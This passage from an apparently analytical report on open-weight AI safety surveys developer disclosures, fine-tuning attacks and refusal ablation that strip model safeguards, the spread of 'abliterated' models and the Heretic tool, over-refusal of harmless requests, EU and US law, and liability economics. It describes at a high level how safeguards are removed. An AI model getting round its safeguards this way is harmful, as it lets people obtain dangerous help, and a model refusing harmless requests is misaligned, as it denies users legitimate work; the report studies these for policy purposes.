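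DeepSeek later disclosed more in its peer-reviewed September 2025 paper on R1, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites as warning that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections.

In a wider survey, Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and read the technical report for each one's most popular model of 2025. The table shows how much space each report gave to choosing training data for safety, and whether it described attacks that alter the model. The countries were not part of their results and were added here.

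| Model | Developer | Country | Choosing data for safety | Attacks that alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | United States | A full section | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | United States | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | United States | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | United States | One to three sentences | No mention |
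| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | China | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group | China | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some of the passages about data concern safety training done after pretraining. Casper and colleagues did not judge the quality of the work. They also left out separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish alongside their main models.

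### Undisclosed tests

A developer marked "No mention" in the table may still have taken steps it did not disclose. Meta's statement about Llama shows that a company can run a test without publishing the result. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may lack methods that work well enough.

A developer might have good reasons to keep a fine-tuning attack private. The details could help criminals, which is why Wallace and colleagues only outlined their method and did not release the altered model. A bad result could also embarrass the company or give a plaintiff evidence that it knew of the danger.

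This makes published results a biased sample. OpenAI had a reassuring result to report. A company with an alarming result might cancel the release, or publish the weights without mentioning the test. Outsiders could treat silence as a bad sign if they knew that every company ran such tests. Because they don't know this, they can't distinguish a company that withheld a bad result from one that never ran the test.

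### How the hidden danger grows with size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* also describes an experiment on what developers miss when they test only the released version of a model. The team removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. In one attack, they fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In another, called refusal ablation, which needs no training, they found the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce it.

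They then measured how often the model complied with dangerous requests, using a new collection that included 283 questions about biological weapons. They also measured how many multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless knowledge it answered correctly. They multiplied the two figures to estimate what they call the model's effective dangerous capabilities.

In biology, the smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the knowledge questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores but raised compliance from less than 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%.

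If both models complied with 95% of requests, the smallest would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. At 5% compliance, they would score 0.03 and 0.04. A developer that tested only the released versions would see almost no difference in safety between them, although the larger one would be much less safe if it complied with most requests.

The scores overstate what the smallest models can do. A model that always complied and guessed at random would score 0.25, and it would score higher if it always chose the longest answer. The estimate may also be too high for any model that is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

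Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for larger models. Refusal ablation caused hardly any damage, though the team could not apply it to the largest model with their equipment. An attacker therefore loses little capability by removing the safeguards, and gains more from doing so as models grow. The models had only ordinary safety training, so the experiment does not show how the gap would change with size if developers used more durable methods.

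### Open releases in 2026

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Their survey covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not show whether the developers of later models, such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, have done the same.

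Z.AI has come close to endorsing such tests as a standard. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, says it is necessary to test a model's worst-case abilities under hostile fine-tuning before an open release. The framework also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework does not say whether those evaluations included a fine-tuning attack.

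A staged release like this gives a developer the advantages of hosting the model until it publishes the weights. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the practices in Casper and colleagues' survey, including staged release. Within about a year, the company was disclosing more about its process.

Thinking Machines, an American company, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than is usual for American AI companies, with almost nothing of interest in the notes on training data. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that model.

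Two weeks later, Thinking Machines set out its approach to safety in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes "robust safety testing", staged releases and research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. That research has a similar aim to the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested. "Robust safety testing" could mean a fine-tuning attack like OpenAI's or a much simpler check that the model refuses harmful requests.

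How Thinking Machines makes money may also affect which safeguards it wants. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on customisation and offers Inkling through Tinker, its fine-tuning service. A safeguard that made Inkling hard to fine-tune would make Tinker less useful. The company therefore has more reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model than to make it resist further training.

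Axios also reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. A developer that carefully filters its own documents could still train on hazardous material from another model's answers unless it filters those too.

### Why companies are hard to compare

All ten models in the 2025 survey had open weights, so the form of access cannot explain why their reports differ. The developer's country might, since all five American developers described some selection of data for safety, compared with one of the five others. But ten models are too few to separate country from other factors that vary with it, such as law, publishing customs and how well the company knows English-speaking critics.

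Law could affect what companies test as well as what they publish. The European Union expects more testing from the developers of the most capable models, even when the weights are open. A company that sells in Europe may do that testing for every customer, while one that sells mainly in a home market outside Europe may not.

A developer's size also affects which tests it can afford. Testing a model against an attack with a million-dollar computing budget would be a minor expense for Google but could cost a university group more than it spent on its whole model. Some of the ten models were probably too weak for such a test to be worthwhile.

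Finally, companies earn money from their models in different ways. IBM sells AI to businesses, which may ask how it chose its training data. IBM's report gave that subject the most space. Nvidia makes money when people buy its processors to run open models. Either company might behave differently from OpenAI even if all three published the same model.

### Comparing models from the same company

Comparing a hosted model with an open one from the same company removes many of these differences, but not all, because a company's open models are rarely as capable as its best hosted model or released on the same date.

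| Company | Hosted model | Open model | Documented safety work | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | Less biology data and a published study of fine-tuning attacks for the open model | Similar general ability; the open model came out about four months later |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma 3 | Several layers of protection for the hosted model; a few sentences on data for the open one | The open model is much less capable |
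| Meta | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Long risk reports for the hosted model; a separate model card for the open one | The open model is smaller, newer and trained on the hosted model's answers |

OpenAI provides the best comparison. Before pretraining gpt-oss, an open model, it removed hazardous material from the data using filters built for GPT-4o, a hosted model. It also cut several collections of biology data by about half, which it had not done for the hosted model o4-mini. This cut is the clearest sign in these companies' documents that a developer put an extra safeguard into the weights of an open model. However, Wallace and colleagues do not say that OpenAI made it because of the open release.

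Cutting half of the biology data had little effect. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models by the same method, the two performed about equally well on biology. The remaining half may have been enough to learn the subject, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document it flagged. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology, which would be true if the model had already learned most of what the missing half contained.

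OpenAI's ordinary refusal training seems to have worked at least as well for its open model, gpt-oss-120b, as for its hosted model, o4-mini. On a difficult set of requests covering 11 kinds of forbidden content, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses more often than o4-mini in nine, equally often in one and less often in one. The two models resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. None of these tests involved fine-tuning, so they show how the models behave before anyone alters them.

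OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, was worse than o4-mini at following a host's instructions when a user tried to override them. It kept hidden instructions secret in 83% of attempts, compared with 99% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that hosts may therefore find it harder to block jailbreaks by giving gpt-oss extra instructions, although they can fine-tune the model to make it more resistant.

OpenAI also accepted a higher level of ability in a hosted product than in an open-weight one. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High capability in biology, with filters and monitoring that it ran itself. A month later it published the open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that even a skilled attacker could not raise it to High. Two releases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a developer makes up for weak control over open weights by publishing a less dangerous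 model.

OpenAI's hosted business made this testing easier. The company already had the training software, the biology data and the internal committee, and it had removed the refusals from ChatGPT agent and fine-tuned o4-mini for similar tests. It also had paying customers who might leave if gpt-oss caused a disaster. A company that only publishes weights would have to build the tests from scratch and would have less income at risk, so it might do much less testing.

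Google's documents allow a weaker comparison between its closed and open models. Casper and colleagues list Google among the companies that reported in 2025 that their closed models were approaching critical levels of risk, and that protect those models with a mixture of training, filters and enforcement. The report on Gemma 3, an open-weight model, had a few sentences on selecting data and did not mention fine-tuning attacks. Google may have thought Gemma too weak to need such safeguards. Hosting a model also does not guarantee strong protection, as FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro showed.

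Meta changed its approach in 2026, when it began hosting its leading model instead of publishing it. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* explains how Meta tested the model against its risk thresholds, who approved the release and how the company protects the weights from theft. Meta extended access to outside developers with version 1.1, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers that version's chemical and biological risks, hacking, loss of control and resistance to attack.

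Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a later version, concluded that the existing layers of protection were adequate, citing as an example the model's strong record of refusing hazardous requests in chemistry and biology. Meta therefore released the model within Meta AI, its own assistant. This safety argument depends on Meta hosting the model, so it would not justify publishing the weights.

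Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and a licence that allows almost any use. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model for people to run on their own machines. Meta released the *Muse Glimmer Model Card* with it. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a separate page for people who run the model on Nvidia's hardware, lists the size of the training data and how Meta collected it as undisclosed. That entry does not show whether Meta filtered the data.

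Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. A developer can keep dangerous subjects out of the answers that the small model learns from, even if it did not filter the large model's training data. It would also have to keep those subjects out of any other data the small model trains on. For a company that decides late to publish a model, filtering during distillation could cost much less than pretraining its largest model again.

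Comparing Muse Spark with Muse Glimmer reveals little about the effect of access, because a more capable model needs a longer risk report whether or not its weights are public. Meta may soon provide a better comparison, since it also plans an open release of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta would then have hosted and open models from the same family, probably with similar abilities. If its report on the open version covered fine-tuning attacks or filtering that its reports on the hosted versions did not, the change of access would be a likely reason.

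## What users do with released models

A company that publishes a model's weights gains little unless people use them, so it has reason to care whether safeguards attract users or drive them away. Most of the evidence on this comes from Hugging Face, where people share thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models. Many are "abliterated", meaning someone has removed their refusals by refusal ablation. Their popularity shows that some users dislike refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how users would treat a model whose refusals they could not remove.

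### Counting the modified models

Researchers usually find altered models by searching for the words their makers use to advertise them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak", and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. The terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could also describe a model with its refusals intact. The search would also miss altered models described in other words.

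Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj chose the 20 partly because they appeared to be modified, so the test can't show how many of the other repositories were mislabelled.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs ran a wider search and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected about 30% as false alarms. It classed 3,471 as original modified models and 8,164 as compressed copies, mostly made by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers. No human checked a sample of these labels, so the error rate is unknown.

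Journalists have reported newer figures. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker counts a slightly wider group in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports the largest figure, which comes from the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism.

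| Source | Date of the count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that match any of 18 terms, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |
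| CBS News | Autumn 2026 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

These figures can't be combined into a trend because each source counted something different. Comparisons within a single source are safer. NPR, for example, reports about 600 abliterated models in 2024, a tenth of the number in May 2026.

### How soon they appear and how many people use them

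Much of the recent growth came from Heretic, a free program released in late 2025 that reduces abliteration to a single command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards.

Modified versions of a model can appear soon after its release. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. He also said that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Both are his own claims about his program. According to a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days. Sokhansanj found that the number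 of modified models jumped after major releases, but did not measure how long they usually took to appear.

Modified models are still a small part of what people download. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj found made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, though that total includes image, speech and other models outside the search. These repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026.

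The share of all adapted models that have had their safeguards removed is harder to estimate. *The ATOM Report* counts adapted models but leaves out copies repackaged for home computers, which make up about two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs linked to safeguard removal. Dividing the 10a Labs count by the count in *The ATOM Report* would therefore give a meaningless percentage.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's figures mix downloads by people with automated requests. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer every day may add a download each day, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face also had no download figures for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories.

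Even with these errors, most people who use open models seem to leave the refusals in place. Many of them may never ask for anything the model would refuse, so this doesn't show that they value the refusals. Users also don't seem to avoid restrictive licences, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that a growing share of downloads went to models whose licences forbid certain uses. But users can ignore a licence, so this finding is weak evidence of how they would respond to safeguards they cannot ignore.

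### Uses that researchers can see

10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on modified models on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that can install and run a model with one command. The Dolphin family of uncensored models, which Ollama offers by default, powered 30% of the applications. Many developers apparently used whichever uncensored model was easiest to install. A safeguard that took an expert a week to remove would therefore delay these developers by about a week, plus the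 time it took someone to package the result.

Public code shows little about how people use models in private. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 services for running language models that anyone could reach over the internet. A survey of this kind would miss a model on a laptop that outsiders can't reach over the internet.

Evidence of harm is also patchy. Tech Against Terrorism found that abliteration cut the safety score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 97 out of 100 to about 3. But CBS News reports that, apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. The group has also recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, but that count covers AI tools in general. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored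 model to research explosives, but it may be impossible to confirm the claim.

The link to harm is much clearer for image models. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. One publisher of open-weight image models had tried to prevent this three years earlier by changing its training data.

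### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator. The earlier version came with a separate filter, which anyone running the model could switch off. Boykis (2022) explains that the filter converted each finished picture into a list of numbers and withheld the picture if that list was too close to any of 17 stored lists representing sensitive concepts. Boykis found that it had blocked a picture of dolphins.

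Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 (Fortune, 2022). A model trained on both sexual images and pictures of children can combine the two, and the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the removal by saying that no critic had given a good reason to publish such a model.

Many users objected. Artnet News quoted one who asked what had happened to the model "being a snapshot of the internet". Creative Bloq quoted another, who wrote that the model could not be as good as earlier ones without so many high-quality images. Others liked the new version, and Mezha.Media reported praise for a feature that used the depth of an existing picture to guide a new one.

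Stability AI changed several things at once in version 2.0, so the complaints are an imprecise measure of how much filtering hurt the company. The new version was also worse at imitating celebrities and named artists, which Stability AI attributed to a new way of encoding text. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, people were angriest about losing the artists' names.

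The Decoder reported that Mostaque also told critics they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. He was reassuring them that the safeguard would not last. Some users had already concluded this, and one told others not to panic because they would soon be able to make nude pictures of celebrities again. A filter that nobody could undo would have prevented more abuse, but Stability AI could not then have told critics that they could retrain the model themselves.

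Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, about two weeks after 2.0. Its announcement said that the first filter had removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing people. The new filter was less aggressive but still removed adult material. The company was therefore partly correcting the filter's accuracy while still aiming to exclude sexual images.

Users who disliked both versions could keep using the older one. In Bulow's analysis, a seller of machines competes with the machines it has already sold. Stability AI was in a similar position because it could not recall its earlier weights. A publisher that adds a strong safeguard to a new model has to improve the model enough that people will still switch to it. A host can avoid this problem by shutting down the old version.

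Some users wanted more protection. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, the operator of a bot that posted images on Twitter asked how to add the old safety filter to version 2.0, which ran without it by default. This is only one person, but any business that shows a model's output to the public would have the same reason to want a filter. The filter would have to work on ordinary requests, and the business may prefer one it can adjust.

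Demand for sexual images continued. 10a Labs reports that in 2026 Venice.ai was selling access to Lustify SDXL, an image model for sexual material. The "SDXL" in its name refers to a later version of Stable Diffusion.

### Three reasons for wanting a modified model

Some people want a modified model because they intend to do harm. NPR reported that when someone on a cybercrime forum wanted AI to make scam calls, another user recommended Heretic. A durable safeguard would drive this person to another model. The publisher would lose a download but probably no revenue, and might avoid a scandal. The lost download would hurt it commercially mainly if investors or customers judged its popularity by downloads.

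Other users are annoyed when a model refuses harmless requests. They may be happy with the original model most of the time and remove its refusals only because they are inaccurate. If removal is difficult, these users have a reason to leave. How many the publisher loses depends on how often the model refuses harmless requests. A company that makes refusals hard to remove therefore also has to make them more accurate, as Stability AI found with its filter.

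A third group, researchers and people who want local control, has more varied needs. A security team may need a model that will imitate an attacker. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (2026) describes a company that sells access to a modified GLM-5.3 for such work. Some security firms find these models useful and others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves, but durable refusals would be a problem for both.

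The Combating Terrorism Center's article lists cost, privacy, legal compliance, control and national independence among the reasons organisations choose open models. None of these requires a model that will help with crime. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers to protect patients' records, for example, may not object to refusals, but it would object if the safeguard also blocked harmless fine-tuning. Weidmann, by contrast, told NPR that he does not want a few companies to decide what is acceptable, so he would probably object even to an accurate safeguard.

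The table sets out how each kind of user would probably respond to three kinds of durable safeguard. These are inferences from the users' reasons, because no one has measured the responses.

| User's aim | Refusals that are hard to remove | A model that resists all fine-tuning | A model without knowledge of biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do harm | Chooses another model | Chooses another model if the refusals get in the way | Leaves only if the plan needs that knowledge |
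| To avoid mistaken refusals | Leaves if they are frequent | Leaves if they are frequent | Stays, unless the work is in a closely related subject |
| To test security | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| To run and adapt a model privately | Stays | Leaves | Stays |

Of these safeguards, removing narrow hazardous knowledge probably drives away the fewest users, because few people need the missing material for legitimate work. In the earlier example based on Commey's model, lost users were part of a safeguard's cost, and a narrow filter could make that part very small. Stability AI faced a harder choice because many of its users wanted sexual images, and its first filter also removed ordinary pictures of people.

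OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives this idea some support. Many people downloaded it even though OpenAI had filtered its training data, although it might have had more downloads without the filter.

There is less evidence on how users respond when refusals are hard to remove, because they have been easy to remove from most models. Microsoft's Phi models may be a partial exception. Sokhansanj found that models based on Phi made up 3.5% of modified models before March 2025 but 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Over the same period, the share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% to 32.1%, and the share based on Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

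Sokhansanj suggests that people found Phi's safeguards harder to remove, perhaps because training for reasoning tasks had embedded them more deeply. If so, people who wanted an uncensored model chose a different one, and Microsoft may have lost few other users because of the safeguards. But people may have modified Phi less because they were less interested in it. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare how often people modified each model with how often they used the original, and test how hard each model's refusals were to remove.

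## Laws, liability and companies' own commitments

Few users reward a publisher of model weights for safeguards that are hard to remove, so most of the pressure to build them would have to come from outside the market. A law can make a developer bear more of the harm by fining it for a careless release or requiring it to compensate victims. Disclosure rules have a weaker effect because they only give customers and investors information to act on. European and American laws mostly place the same duties on developers of hosted and published models, but those duties are much harder to meet once the weights are public.

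### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that exempt developers from outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

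According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the AI Act's exemption for open models if it charges for commercial use or, in most cases, if it collects personal data in return for access. The exemption so favours developers that earn nothing directly from their weights. In the free-weights extension of Laufer and colleagues' model, these developers have the least reason to invest in safety. Like the openness threshold that Qiu and colleagues studied, the exemption rewards openness without requiring safeguards.

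The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. Gomes notes that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Above that level, a publisher has the same duties as a host. The publisher must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft until it releases them.

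### What the Code of Practice asks about removable safeguards

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. The French developer Mistral committed to it, according to Özcan and colleagues, while Meta refused.

Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. This comes close to requiring durable safeguards. A company that hosts its model and does not sell fine-tuning could meet the requirement with good classifiers, but one that publishes the weights would have to show that the safeguards inside them survive an attack, or that the model is acceptably safe without them.

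The Code's measure on safeguards does not specify how much data, computing or time safeguards must withstand. The Code is more exact about theft, defining one kind of outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Without a similar figure for fine-tuning attacks, a developer could choose a short test that its safeguard will pass.

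Other parts of the Code make that harder. When a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin because people might get around its safeguards or switch them off. It must tell the EU's AI Office how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the model at its full ability, a comparison close to what *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measured. It must also let independent evaluators use the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already judged acceptable. This access would help outsiders test how durable a hosted model's safeguards are.

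If the risks are too high, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, though it can do little once it has published the weights.

The Code also excuses a company from protecting a model's weights if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is reasonable, since a thief could download the better model instead. But each strong open release removes the legal reason to guard some hosted models. A company that worries less about theft has less reason to build lasting safeguards into the weights.

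The rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will be in 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. A large company that gives its weights away therefore risks a large fine even if it earns nothing from them. The Commission can impose the fine without connecting the model to a particular crime.

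### When someone else alters the model

A company that modifies a model can become its legal provider, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the usual threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must then meet all the duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Documentation duties cover only the modification, according to a recital in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition.

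Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attack on the filtered models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in their original training. It would have needed about 600 times as many tokens to reach the one-third threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous changes use too little computing to count. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission might still treat a small change as significant, but someone who uploads an abliterated model has little reason to expect that.

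Gomes points out that companies which deploy modified models can be liable under Europe's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that go on sale from December 2026, but not to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that sold a harmful chatbot built on an uncensored model might therefore have to pay damages, while an anonymous hobbyist who shared that model for free probably would not. A rule aimed only at downstream companies would not necessarily help, because a weak one can backfire by letting the original developer do less about safety.

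### American state and federal law

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers responsible for some modified versions of their models. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled mass casualties or comparable disasters. Derivatives included copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

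SB 1047 and the European guidelines both use a computing threshold to decide when someone who modifies a model takes over responsibility for it. Below that threshold, the modifier usually has no duties as a provider in Europe, whereas SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for the altered copy. The bill did not specify how durable safeguards had to be, but a developer that relied on refusals it knew people could remove in minutes would have struggled to show reasonable care.

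California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them and tell the state about serious incidents. They must not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar after amendments brought it closer to SB 53. Neither law requires safeguards to survive fine-tuning. A developer could comply by accurately describing safeguards that are easy to remove, although the description might hurt its reputation.

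Federal policy has concentrated on trade and competition with China. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models that July. A year later, the administration responded more harshly to the release of Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building the model by copying answers from Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then raised the possibility of sanctions.

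Stout opposes such controls and argues that they would do little to stop people from using published weights. Sanctions can restrict what American firms supply to Moonshot, but they do not stop an American from downloading a public file. Export rules generally do not cover freely published software, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials. The accusations against Moonshot concern copying and smuggled chips, so building stronger safeguards into K3 would not have answered them.

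### Liability can reward durability or prevent release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can easily foresee that someone will remove its refusals, because people have already done this to thousands of models. A court would find it harder to decide what a careful developer should have done about it. Researchers have broken most of the tamper-resistant methods they tested, so a developer that doesn't use one may not be careless. Filtering the training data, releasing the model in stages and keeping it private are more realistic alternatives.

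Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 10 more by publishing a model than by keeping it private. With ordinary safeguards, misuse of the published model causes harm worth 40. A durable safeguard costs 4 and reduces the harm to 15 if it works well, or to 30 if it works poorly. The table shows the developer's gain compared with keeping the model private.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Ordinary safeguards | Durable safeguard that works well | Durable safeguard that works poorly |
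|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 30% | −2 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 50% | −10 | −1.5 | −9 |

If the lasting safeguard works well, the developer does best to use it when liable for between 16% and 40% of the harm. With less liability, the developer publishes the model with ordinary safeguards, and with more, it keeps the model private. If the lasting safeguard works poorly, the developer never uses it, and does not release the model if liability exceeds 25%. Liability can therefore encourage lasting safeguards only where engineers know how to build them, as they may for narrow biological knowledge but do not yet for refusals.

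Keeping the model private may be the right result if publishing it would do more harm than good. But the developer ignores benefits to other people, so it may also keep the model private when publishing would benefit society overall. For example, if publishing with the effective safeguard also gave other people benefits worth 30, society would gain 21, but a developer that bore half the harm would still keep the model private.

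AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against such liability. Several American states have tried to extend developers' liability to misuse or modification by other people. The article argues that these rules discourage open releases in particular, because companies that host their models control them and can more easily meet vague standards of care. It favors outside evaluations before release and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. The article gives no figures for how many releases liability has prevented, and developers also keep models private for commercial reasons.

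Stout would place more responsibility on companies that provide access to models, because they can often prevent misuse most easily. They see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. This is a good argument for making hosts liable, including those that run other companies' open-weight models. But when someone runs a model on a private computer, no company monitors its use, and the easiest remaining precaution may be one the developer takes before release.

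Strict rules in one country could also move releases elsewhere or push users towards foreign providers, as Gomes warns. Many of the strongest open-weight models already come from China, where an American victim would struggle to collect damages. If American publishers withdrew, their users could switch to these models, so harm might fall much less than the number of American releases does. A country can still influence foreign developers that sell hosted access or other products there, because they have local income to protect.

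### Proving which model caused the harm

To win damages, a victim might have to prove that an AI model contributed to the harm, that the model came from the developer's weights, and that a better safeguard would have prevented the harm. A company that hosts the model may have logs that help prove the first point, but a criminal who runs a downloaded copy can delete any logs it creates. The third point is hard to prove whenever the criminal could have used another model instead.

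The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes several ways to trace models. A developer can put a fingerprint in the weights, so that investigators can recognise altered copies, or a watermark in the model's output. Researchers can also infer which original model a copy was made from. Skilled users can defeat these methods with some effort. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the original model, and investigators would still have to find out who removed its safeguards and whether stronger ones would have helped.

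These difficulties reduce the share of harm that a developer expects to pay for. If a victim had a 50% chance of proving each of the three points, and the chances were independent, only one claim in eight would succeed, so a developer legally liable for all the harm would expect to pay for 12.5% of it. In the earlier example, that is too little to make even the effective safeguard worthwhile. Fines for failing to test or protect a model avoid much of this problem, because regulators can impose them without tracing any particular harm.

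### Promises that companies can change

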